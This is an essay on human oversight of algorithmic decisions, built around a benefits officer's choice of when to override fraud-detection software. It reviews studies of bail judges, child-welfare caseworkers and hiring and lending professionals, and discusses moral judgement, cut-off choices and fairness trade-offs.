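In any two-way decision, whoever is more accurate overall will be right in most of the disagreements, although the exact numbers here depend on the mistakes being independent. Claims that the officer and the software both get right add equally to their scores, so the software's lead of 100 right decisions must come from claims on which they disagree. The officer should therefore treat a disagreement as some evidence that she is wrong.

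The software may be much less accurate on some kinds of claims than it is overall. In the earlier example, it was only 70% accurate for people who work irregular hours. If the officer is right about 80% of these claims and her mistakes are again independent of the software's, she is right in 24 of every 38 disagreements. She would do well to trust her own view on these claims and defer to the software on claims from people with steady wages.

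The best reason to override is information the software lacks. Suppose the officer has a document the software never received in 40 of the 260 disagreements, and she is right in 36 of those 40. If she overrides only in those 40 cases, she corrects 36 errors and adds four, so the office's wrong decisions fall from 100 to 68. In the other 220 disagreements, where she has only her general impression, she is right just 44 times.

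New information helps only if it turns up more often with wrong decisions than with right ones. Of the week's 80 flags, 20 are wrong. If six of the wrong flags and one of the 60 right ones come with a letter from a hospital, six of the seven flags with letters are wrong. But suppose half the claimants in each group sound nervous on the telephone. Ten of those 40 flags are wrong, the same 25% as among all 80. A claimant's nervousness should therefore make no difference to the officer's decision, even though the software had no data on it.

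She can also go wrong by counting the same fact twice. If the software already gives weight to missed interviews, they give her no further reason to believe its flag.

These calculations fit the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-machine teams did worse on average than their better member. Langer, Baum and Laux, writing in In-Mind, add that when the AI was better than the human, involving the human tended to make decisions less accurate. Those experiments used older systems, but the In-Mind article also cites two 2025 papers, by Hemmer and colleagues and by Rieger and colleagues, which suggest that the pair still rarely beats the AI alone. They report that people find errors harder to spot as systems become more advanced. If so, the overseer's hit rate falls as systems improve, while the ratio she needs rises.

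### Bail judges and an algorithm

Studies of officials at work help show what separates a good override from a bad one, which averages from experiments don't show. In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while 10% did better.

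In their 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues describe 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended detention for the riskiest 16%. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of "misconduct", meaning failure to appear in court or another arrest. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of the recommendations to detain one.

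A judge may override an algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, even if she agrees with its ranking of defendants by risk. To remove this effect, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 defendants out of 100, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the 80 whom the algorithm scored as safest had been released instead. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in leniency would have had the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

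A further difficulty was that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. This gave them an estimate of the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people whom stricter judges had detained.

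At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct among released defendants than the algorithm's would have. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. A more sophisticated algorithm would have done better than 95% of the judges.

The misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for releasing everyone. This result is damning, but less than it sounds, because releasing everyone would still have led to more cases of misconduct. The judges released 83% of defendants, so there were about 132 cases per 1,000 defendants, compared with an estimated 147 if they had released everyone.

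### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify which ones were in the best 10%. Angelova and colleagues therefore split the judges into those who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm and all the others. The first group had 3.5 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm on average, and the second had 1.5 points less. These differences were not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half.

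The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges and for similar risk scores, and they gave much the same weight to the facts that it used. Angelova and colleagues found that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. No other characteristic they tested, including experience, politics and having a law degree, made a statistically significant difference.

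The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, so whatever else they considered was helping them, while the weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs.

The weaker judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient than the stronger judges towards defendants with recorded aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. After the weaker judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges showed no detectable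 change.

In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, and less on demographic facts such as race. They also more often required supervision or drug and alcohol treatment as a condition of release, and less often demanded money. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from helping defendants stay out of trouble, rather than from better predictions about who would.

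The findings come from one city, and the judges had little chance to learn anything in person. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. An officer who confirms or cancels suspensions without telephoning anyone is in much the same position, but the findings apply less to an officer who talks to the claimants.

### Hotline workers and faulty scores

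An earlier study of child welfare was more encouraging. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to a hotline, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its hotline workers a tool that used government records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. A technical fault then set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so workers saw the wrong score for some families.

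In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a tool that had shown workers some wrong scores, an error no researcher could ethically have arranged. Using data on 11,802 referrals, they compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

Workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. The results supported their judgement, as more than half of the underestimated families they sent went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

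They were worse at noticing when a score was too high. If the tool put a family in its highest-risk category, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers still declined to investigate 34% of the families in this category. The figure was 43% for families who were there only because of the fault, which is a fairly small difference.

The tool influenced the workers' decisions. Before it was introduced, they sent for investigation 58% of the families it would have placed in the highest category, and afterwards they sent 71%. This comparison matters because a worker who never looked at the score would also seem to be correcting its errors, since her decisions would be the same whatever it was.

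De-Arteaga and colleagues think two things helped. The workers had heard the call and could look up the original records, which still contained the history that the tool had lost. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would have done as well.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a follow-up with nearly the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the fault using regressions. They found slight automation bias where workers needed a supervisor's approval, but concluded that workers overrode the faulty scores appropriately in most cases. Differences by race and income were also smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced. They counted an override as corrective when the tool had miscalculated the score, which is a looser test than whether the decision was wrong,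 because a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family.

### Caseworkers who kept to their first view

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment and decided which to investigate. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score, and told those teams to look at it only after an initial discussion.

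The score changed a decision in only two cases. In one, a team had decided not to investigate possible physical abuse, but took its doubts about the child's cuts more seriously after seeing a score of 16. Across the referrals, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, but the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with the odds of investigation being up to about 80% higher when the score was ten points higher.

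When a score matched the caseworkers' own judgment, they took it as confirmation and never questioned it. They found mid-range scores useless because they had to either investigate or not. When a score contradicted their judgment, they looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong.

Some of the caseworkers' reasons were good. The tool did not use the current report, so it could not account for a new injury or for a social worker who was already helping the family. Other reasons were mistaken, and an overseer who corrects for a flaw the machine doesn't have introduces a new error. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this tool did not use criminal records.

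Eiermann and colleagues show how caseworkers justify keeping their own view over the score. They did not measure whether the decisions were right, so their study does not show that the caseworkers should have followed the score, or how often they should override it. The score predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years, which is a different question from whether the report deserved an investigation. Even at the top score of 20, only 35% of children were removed.

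The pattern should still worry the benefits office. If the officer checks the software's reasoning only when she dislikes the result, she will find faults mainly in the decisions she already wanted to change. She could guard against this by asking whether the same weakness would have bothered her if the software had agreed with her.

### Why the studies disagree

The three groups of officials worked under different conditions, and the researchers judged their overrides by different standards:

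| Study | What the overseers knew that the machine did not | What made overriding harder | What researchers compared decisions with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | Other details in a written report | No formal obstacle | Misconduct under the algorithm at the same release rate |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The call, and the correct records | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores | The score the tool should have shown |
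| Eiermann and colleagues | The current report and local circumstances | A supervisor might reverse the decision | The score itself |

The kind of error explains much of the conflict. The hotline workers were correcting a malfunction. A worker who knew that a family had a long history with the county could see that a low score made no sense, just as the benefits officer can see that the wages belong to another man. The judges, by contrast, were trying to improve on an algorithm that worked as intended. It misjudged people who looked safe and then failed to appear, or who looked dangerous but would have caused no trouble, and little in the file would have revealed these mistakes.

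The same person may therefore be fairly good at noticing when a tool is broken but poor at improving on one that works. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether hotline workers beat a properly functioning tool, and Angelova and colleagues did not test whether judges would notice a broken one. An office could reasonably ask an overseer to watch for malfunctions but leave most ordinary predictions alone.

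The type of task may also affect which way people err. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the right answer, and the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in forecasts about what people will do. Someone with algorithm aversion stops using a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Every forecasting tool makes mistakes, so an overseer who watches one for long enough will have a reason to abandon it, even if her own forecasts are worse.

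Override rates also depend on the consequences of disagreeing. Economists call one version of this idea *recommendation-dependent preferences*. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a recommendation can change what a person wants to do as well as what she believes, because she treats it as a default that carries a penalty for departing from it. A doctor may fear the consequences of ignoring a recommended procedure even when she doubts it. In signal detection terms, this raises her threshold for overriding without changing her sensitivity. The bail judges faced no formal obstacle and overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, so a lack of freedom to override does not explain their poor results.

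Finally, only the judges had a single goal that researchers could measure. A child welfare worker also has to consider whether the county has enough investigators and whether someone is already visiting the family. She may depart from a risk score for one of these reasons even when she agrees with it.

### Instructions for the officer

Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits everyone, because the best judges improve on the algorithm but most would do better to follow it. An office can't act on this when hiring, since a candidate's background is a poor predictor of how well she will override. It would have to find that out from her results, which takes time and a way to measure her hits and false alarms.

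Until then, the office could let the officer override only when she could name a fact that the software did not have and explain how it affects the claim. A hospital letter or a payroll record with the wrong date of birth would qualify. A feeling that the claimant sounded honest would not, unless the office had found that such feelings were usually right. The rule would have prevented some but not all of the weaker judges' mistakes, because a missing telephone number is also a fact that an algorithm may not have.

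A strict version of the rule would go too far. An officer may notice that something is wrong before she can say what it is, and some claimants have a good case but no documents. If a wrongful suspension is much worse than an overpayment, the officer could postpone the suspension in these cases while she makes another call.

To apply any such rule, she needs to know what the software took into account. The Douglas County caseworkers had three hours of training and still didn't know which records went into the score. They would have learned from a one-page list of inputs that it didn't include criminal records. She also needs the error rate for the kind of claim in front of her, and the office's view of how much worse one mistake is than the other.

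The office should keep a record of the officer's reasons for overriding the software, because the software should probably take account of any reason that keeps turning out to be right. If hospital stays explain a large share of the wrong flags, the supplier can add them as an input. The officer must then be told, so that she stops adjusting for hospital stays herself.

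## Making ethical judgements in a single case

An office can count hits and false alarms only if it knows which of the machine's decisions were wrong. In the case of the woman who missed two interviews because she was in hospital, the software used correct facts and followed the rule, so no record can show whether its decision was wrong.

Real cases are rarely this clear. Suppose an ambulance took her to hospital on the morning of the first interview. The second interview was nine days later, when she was still on the ward. She was well enough by then to phone the office but did not.

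### From the file to a reason

The officer has to notice that the case raises an ethical question before she can judge it. The file shows two absences after four years without any. An officer who wonders what changed will telephone to find out, but one in a hurry will see only the two absences and confirm the suspension.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people can be very good at making ethical judgements in a single case. A morally important fact can give them pause even when they are not looking for it. In the paper's main example, a military targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier whom an army may lawfully attack, but miss that he is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. Wood and Rebera claim only that the system misses facts that might make a person hesitate, and do not say whether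 killing him would be morally permissible.

Next, the officer has to see whether the rule fits the case, so she needs to know what the rule is for. If the interviews exist to find people who have stopped cooperating, the first absence is no evidence of that. The second is harder to dismiss, because the rule is partly meant to identify people who don't contact the office. But a seriously ill person could easily forget an appointment. The officer must also check whether the regulations let her accept a good excuse. If they don't, she should pass the file to someone with the authority to make an exception.

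The officer then weighs the considerations. If she suspends the payments, the woman would lose her rent money while she is recovering, and would be no more cooperative than she has been for four years. But the office depends on claimants telling it when they can't come, and others have rung from their hospital beds. The officer could keep paying her, book a new interview for the following week, and explain that she should ring next time. This would largely address both concerns. Much of the skill in weighing considerations is finding an option like this, which the "confirm" and "cancel" buttons do not offer.

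Better evidence would not help the officer in this case, because she may be certain of every fact and still not know what to do. This differs from deciding when to override, where the harm of each mistake determined how sure of the facts she needed to be.

Finally, the officer needs a reason that would hold for similar cases. "I felt sorry for her" would not do, because the officer may not feel sorry for the next person. "An emergency kept her from the first interview, and she was too ill for us to blame her for not ringing about the second" is better. The officer can test this reason by changing the details. It should also apply to a man with a serious head injury who was rude to the officer last year. If she is reluctant to apply it to him, it was not her real reason. She might also want to excuse a father who spent both days beside his sick child. If so, she cares about whether a person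 could reasonably have come, and she should write that in the file.

Computer scientists have a related idea called *individual fairness*. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) explains that a system is fair in this sense when people with the same attributes receive similar predictions. But the definition does not specify which attributes count. The software does not distinguish the woman in hospital from a man who overslept twice, since each has two absences. Someone has to judge that the difference between them matters before anyone can say whether the office has treated like cases alike.

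### Practical wisdom

Aristotle called the ability to judge well in particular situations *practical wisdom*. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, think that overseers need it and that no procedure can replace it. They draw on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who sees practical wisdom as combining reasoning with perception, emotion and an understanding of other people. On this view, the officer's concern for a sick woman is part of how she sees what is at stake, but it cannot settle the matter by itself.

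Crafa and Scantamburlo also use the historian Lorraine Daston's distinction between treating a rule as an algorithm, to follow mechanically, and treating it as a model, to adapt to new circumstances. Children use models when they absorb how their parents behave and improvise in situations their parents never faced. If the interview rule is a model, recognising exceptions is part of applying it, so the officer who keeps paying the woman is following the rule well rather than bending it out of kindness.

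Many oversight arrangements are odd because, according to Crafa and Scantamburlo, organisations bring in a human to exercise discretion and then describe her work as another procedure. A benefits office, for example, might give its officer a list of acceptable excuses, such as illness, bereavement and jury service. The list would save time in ordinary cases and remind her of excuses she might forget. But she would still have to decide whether "illness" covers a man who did not leave his bed for two days after receiving an eviction notice. If the office added "severe distress" to the list, she would then have to decide what counts as severe.

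Wood and Rebera go further, claiming that no one can codify this sensitivity to circumstances. If people could, they add, they would probably have coded it into the machines already. This argument is unconvincing, because machines can learn from examples what people cannot codify, as they have in recognising faces. Software trained on thousands of well-decided files might learn to query a suspension after four years of perfect attendance. There are better reasons to want an officer with good judgement. Somebody would have to judge which files were well decided, and, as Wood and Rebera also stress, a machine cannot take responsibility for the result.

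Wood and Rebera do not want judgement to replace rules. If the officer's intuition departs widely from the office's rules, they think she should reconsider, because she may have overlooked something important.

### The case for consistency

Corrêa and colleagues illustrate how attention to circumstances can make decisions fairer. A teacher notices that a student keeps doing badly, talks to him, and finds out that he has a learning disability or looks after his siblings. She gives him longer deadlines or a different kind of assessment. Applying the same standard to everyone would have penalised him for obstacles the other students did not face.

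But the teacher has to notice him first. Another student with the same troubles may hide them, or may annoy her so much that she never asks. The same kind of bias can affect the officer's judgement at every stage. She may wonder about one claimant's absences and not another's, believe an excuse because it resembles her own experience, or find the perfect compromise only for people she likes.

Suppose that each month 40 claimants miss two interviews because they are seriously ill. Twenty of them explain themselves well on the telephone, and the officer cancels 15 of their suspensions. The other 20 are frightened of officials or speak the language badly, and she cancels five of theirs. All 20 cancellations are right. But claimants in the first group have a 75% chance of keeping their rent money, compared with 25% in the second, and the difference is not due to how ill they are.

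A strict rule would close this gap. It would also be predictable, and nobody would have to tell a stranger about an illness to keep their home. But it would suspend all 40 claimants, including the 20 whom the officer would have protected. Finding the 20 people the officer wrongly refused would also treat like cases alike, so that principle is no reason to prefer the strict rule. But it is a strong reason not to give the officer discretion without ever checking who benefits from it.

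### Professionals with a fair and an unfair system

The EDPS lists promoting fairness as one effect of effective oversight. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested whether individual professionals achieve this in hiring and lending decisions. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results.

In the first stage, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants for jobs and loans. To show how productive they were, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To show whether they repaid loans, each received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which an investment turned into 300. They then chose how much to return to the lender. On average, they got 61 sums right and repaid 108 units.

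The researchers used these results to train two kinds of system to predict who would perform well. The "generic" system took account of gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" system left both out and used only age, education, income and an interview score. It was less accurate, at about 85% against 91–92% for the generic one.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some had no advisory system, some had the fair one, and some had the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair system that relying on it would not. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired did more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more.

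| Advice | Professionals | Units repaid to bankers | If bankers had followed the advice | Sums by recruiters' choices | If recruiters had followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | 109 | – | 59 | – |
| Fair system | 474 | 107 | 115 | 60 | 61 |
| Generic system | 477 | 110 | 120 | 60 | 65 |

Without advice, the professionals did no better than chance, and advice did not improve their results. Even when the system favoured one applicant most strongly, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They would have earned more by following the advice, but the figures for doing so may be too high because the researchers did not test the systems on separate applicants.

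The study's best-known result is that the professionals followed the fair system no more often than the generic one. This is less striking than it sounds because they rarely followed either, so a difference in how they treat good and bad advice would be hard to detect.

Even so, the systems changed who got the jobs and loans. Without advice, the professionals as a whole favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair system removed the bias against men, but German professionals remained biased against Italians. With the generic system, the professionals chose fewer Italians. This change was larger among the Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against their compatriots when they decided alone.

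The generic system's effect on gender bias is less clear. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter conference paper, concludes that the system turned the bias against men into one against women. The detailed analysis in the full report describes a smaller bias against men overall and a reversal among male professionals.

Before they saw any applicants, only 17% of the professionals said that gender was irrelevant to their choice, and only 10% said this of nationality. Those who said they preferred a certain nationality or gender tended to choose it, about equally with either system or with none. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair system partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. The fair system did not increase this discrimination, as it might have if people had used its neutral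 scores to discriminate more precisely.

Professionals with the generic system rated it just as fair as those with the fair system rated theirs, even though the researchers had told the professionals which kind they had. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on overseers to recognise unfairness. How much the professionals said they relied on the advice also bore no relation to how often they followed it. An officer's assurance that she watches for discrimination is therefore poor evidence that she does.

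The experiment supports the case for consistency, but it does not refute the case for practical wisdom, because it shows how people use discretion when they have no information of their own. The professionals saw the same facts as the generic system, could not talk to the applicants or receive a hospital letter from them, and never learned how their choices turned out.

### Putting the company first

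The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, all volunteers, for an hour each. Seven also joined group workshops. The interviewees distinguished their own biases from those of their organisation and of society. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

The finding that professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness comes from these 13 volunteers, not from the 1,411 participants in the main experiment. The JRC team's short summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that professionals "often" prioritised company interests, but 13 volunteers are too few to establish this. The professionals in the main experiment rated fairness and efficiency as about equally important, but these ratings were self-reports, and their self-reports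 had proved unreliable in other ways.

The interviews are more useful for showing how loyalty can affect a decision. In the case of the woman in hospital, an officer who sees herself as the office's representative may ask what her manager would want. If the manager cares most about savings, the officer may confirm the suspension without feeling that she has sacrificed fairness, because she does not think it is her job to decide what is fair.

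The interviewees also believed that they were better than a machine at judging individual circumstances and qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview. Their results in the experiment offer no support for this belief, though the experiment gave them little chance to show this ability. They wanted feedback on whether their decisions were right, and more guidance on when to override. These requests are sensible, and an office that ignores them is partly responsible if its overseers judge poorly.

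Overseers may also struggle to recognise unfairness when a system reflects their own biases. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes an exercise in which experts played developers, overseers and the people affected by systems in healthcare and welfare. They concluded that both systems had been built on the overseers' biased intuitions, so the overseers found the results convincing. Every group felt powerless to change the system and assumed that the others had more control. People in a short role-play may not behave like real officers, but overseers' biases could easily be built into the benefits office's software too. If the software learned from the officer's past decisions, its flags would repeat her biases and so look reasonable to her.

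### Practising moral judgement

If overseers need practical wisdom, an office has to find people who have it or help them develop it. Crafa and Scantamburlo propose *moral exercises*, which they base on how early monastic communities made decisions together. The exercises do not teach participants which actions are right. They give them practice in examining their own reactions, listening to others and reaching a judgement about a concrete case. A full session works like this:

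1. A moderator describes an AI system and asks participants to draw on their experience and judgement rather than only their technical skills.
2. Each participant writes privately about the values at stake and the risks, and selects the risk that seems most important. They do the same for recommendations. The worksheets leave room for only a few sentences.
3. Everyone sits in a circle and reads out what they wrote, without explaining or defending it. The others write down what they hear as faithfully as they can.
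4. Each participant reads out one recommendation from somebody else that seems especially relevant.
5. After reviewing their notes alone, participants form small groups. Each group picks the two recommendations with the most support and writes a third, which may rescue a good idea that only one person had.
6. The groups compare their lists, and the moderator ranks the recommendations by how many groups chose them.

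The rule against commenting makes it harder for a confident speaker to dominate, and writing first means people commit to a view before they hear what their manager thinks.

Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots in 2024. The first involved 13 employees of an Italian digital services company, who spent half a day on an AI assistant that their company was developing. They recommended that a committee from several disciplines monitor the assistant's quality, and the company used a report of the session in its later work on the assistant. On a five-point scale, the employees gave the session 4.2 for stimulating ethical reflection and 4.8 for how comfortable they felt.

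In the second pilot, 20 participants at an AI ethics workshop had 90 minutes to discuss a fictional university's AI tutor. They tended to fall back on stock phrases such as "checking for bias" and "human in the loop", perhaps because the system would never affect them. In the third, 15 students at a German university discussed a similar chatbot. One student said that, working alone, they would have put sustainability first, but the group settled on shared concerns such as data privacy. Both pilots skipped the final small-group stage for lack of time.

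The pilots show that people are willing to take part, that they take the exercise seriously when the system is real to them, and that it can produce recommendations an organisation can use. They do not show that anyone's judgement improved, because nobody tested the participants before and after or compared them with people who had spent the time in an ordinary meeting. No participant had to decide about an individual while a queue of other cases built up. Crafa and Scantamburlo moderated the sessions themselves and acknowledge that the effect on participants is hard to measure. Since they believe that virtues develop through regular practice, a single session would have little effect even by their own account.

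Some participants asked what guaranteed that the recommendations were morally correct. Crafa and Scantamburlo reply that the quality of a decision process is easier to judge than the correctness of a moral decision. This is a fair answer when reasonable people disagree, but a good process can still lead a group to a bad conclusion. Twelve officers who all see themselves as guardians of the office's budget might listen attentively to each other and still agree to suspend the woman in hospital. Some employees in the first pilot also worried about speaking in front of their superiors.

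The benefits office could adapt the exercise to address part of this problem. Once a month, several officers could review the same five old files, with the names removed, and each write down a decision and a reason before discussing them. The officers would practise on the kind of case they face, and the office would see where they decide the same case differently. Someone who advises claimants could join them, since officers who share an assumption are unlikely to notice it.

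### How much to ask of an officer

Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a finite resource. Fatigue, stress and too many decisions use it up, and hard decisions use up more of a beginner's than an expert's. They imagine it as a meter that runs from 100 down to 0. Someone should hand work to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out. If she does so and finishes the day well above zero, she has delegated too much.

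The meter is only an illustration, since nobody can measure how much judgement an officer has left. Using up all of an officer's capacity by the end of the day would also be a poor target for the benefits office. An officer who has almost none left by five o'clock is in no state to decide the file she opens at half past four, and that claimant's rent matters as much as anyone's. It would be better to schedule the difficult files for the morning and leave some capacity unused.

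The limit on time is easier to calculate. Suppose that 60 of the week's 80 flagged files are straightforward and take 15 minutes each, while the other 20 involve circumstances like the woman's and take 75 minutes each, including a telephone call and a written reason. The straightforward files take 15 hours and the difficult ones 25, which fills a 40-hour week. If the number of difficult files rises to 40, the work takes 60 hours. Better judgement can't make up the extra 20 hours, so the office has to appoint a second officer or let payments continue until the officer reaches each file.

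Wood and Rebera would take these decisions away from people who lack the necessary self-knowledge, honesty or courage, and limit the discretion of those who are exhausted or new. This is reasonable in principle, and a new officer could begin with the straightforward files. But a manager who wants more suspensions could use such a rule to remove an officer just because she cancels too many. The office should therefore require evidence from her files and have someone outside the chain of command review it.

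An officer who has enough time and some practice with real files can reasonably be expected to notice when a file doesn't make sense, contact the claimant, consider what the rule is for, and write down a reason she would apply to others. She can also be expected to refer a case she can't resolve to a colleague and, provided she won't be punished for it, to record her disagreement when she thinks the office's interest is leading to an unfair result.

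She cannot reasonably be expected to make the whole system fair, because she sees one file at a time. The 20 sick people whose suspensions she wrongly confirmed would look to her like separate people with weak excuses. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations review overrides for bias, show decision-makers data on their own choices, and check the fairness of the final decisions as well as the software's advice. In the benefits office, somebody else would have to compare the two groups of sick claimants and tell her what she had missed. That person would also need the authority to have the 20 files reopened.

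## Making political judgements as an overseer

Reopening those 20 files would correct 20 decisions, but it would not change the choices that sent the files to the officer. Somebody decided what the software should look for and how suspicious a claim must look before it flags one. These are political judgements because they determine whose losses the office will accept for the sake of other people's gains. People usually make them long before the officer opens a file, and she may see them only as a number on her screen.

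### Who chose the cut-off

Suppose the software gives each claim a score from 0 to 100 and flags every claim above 70. In a normal week it flags 80 claims, 60 correctly and 20 wrongly. Lowering the cut-off to 60 would produce 150 flags, 90 correct and 60 wrong. The office would catch 30 more people who are not entitled to their money, but it would put another 40 honest claimants at risk of losing theirs. The officer would also have 16 minutes for each file instead of half an hour.

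The software's predictions are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to decide which cut-off is right. As with overrides, the right cut-off depends on how much worse a wrongful suspension is than an overpayment.

Ji describes an even earlier choice. Before a system can score anyone, somebody has to choose a measurable substitute for what the institution cares about, such as predicted cost for need or a score for merit. The benefits office might use past suspensions as a measure of fraud, although some of those suspensions were wrong.

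### From a prediction to a recommendation

Turning a prediction of what will happen into a recommendation about what to do requires someone to decide which outcomes matter most. Institutions often introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changes people's decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found a place that introduced predictions before recommendations.

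Court employees in Kentucky used a checklist, mostly about criminal history, to give each arrested person a risk score from 0 to 24. They then telephoned a judge, who heard only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24) and set bail within a few minutes. In June 2011 a new law left the scores unchanged but recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money.

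About 90% of cases fell below the cut-off of 14, but judges had previously set bail without money in only 32% of cases. To match their existing practice, the state would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4. Albright therefore calls the cut-off a "normative decision". The state wanted judges to be more lenient, but it could have used the same scores to ask them to be stricter.

Albright studied about 131,000 cases and compared defendants who came under the recommendation with high-risk defendants, who did not. Lenient decisions rose by about half, or 15 percentage points from 31%. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of this rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored it. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants close to the cut-off.

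The recommendation also changed decisions in cases where judges learned nothing new from the risk level. Among people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors, the share of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the blame for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the state's advice. This explanation fits the results, but judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's policy. They could override it by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk", and they still required money in roughly half of the cases it covered. The study does not show whether the extra leniency was good.

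On either explanation, whoever chose the cut-off influenced thousands of decisions that judges formally made. In the benefits office, the same prediction could appear as "score 72" or as "suspend", but the officer would probably confirm more suspensions if she saw "suspend". The office should show her the score separately from the advice, and tell her who chose the cut-off and why.

### A choice that monitoring cannot settle

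Suppose the council asks whether the software treats two groups of claimants fairly. Each group has 1,000 people, and 20% of group A and 10% of group B commit fraud. In both groups, the software catches 60% of the people who commit fraud, and 60% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People committing fraud | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 40 |
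| Share of fraud caught | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 10% (80 of 800) | 4.4% (40 of 900) |

The software treats the groups equally by the first two percentages, but the third shows that an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to come under suspicion as one in group B.

This is not a fault that the supplier can repair. Let *p* be the fraud rate in a group, *c* the share of fraud that the software catches, and *v* the share of its flags that are correct. Correct flags make up *cp* of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, and innocent people make up 1 − *p* of the group. The share of innocent people flagged is therefore:

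c × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must differ too. The only exceptions are software that never flags an innocent person and software that catches no fraud. Alexandra Chouldechova, one of the researchers who studied the Allegheny County hotline, published this relationship in 2017.

The office can equalise the third measure only by giving up one of the others. It could flag fewer people in group A, until only 4.4% of the innocent people in that group were flagged. If its flags stayed equally accurate, it would then catch about 27% of the fraud in group A, compared with 60% in group B. Or it could flag another 50 innocent people in group B, which would raise that group's rate to 10% as well but help nobody.

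Each measure reflects a reasonable concern. An innocent member of group A cares about her chance of being flagged. The officer wants a flag to mean the same thing for everyone, and the public may want the office to look equally hard for fraud in both groups. Monitoring can measure all three precisely, but it can't show which one to sacrifice.

It can help with a related factual question. If the office has investigated group A twice as thoroughly for years, the recorded fraud rates of 20% and 10% may partly reflect where the office looked. The office can also make the choice less painful by changing what happens after a flag. If a flag led to a telephone call instead of a suspension, innocent people in group A would still receive more calls, but they would not lose their rent money as a result.

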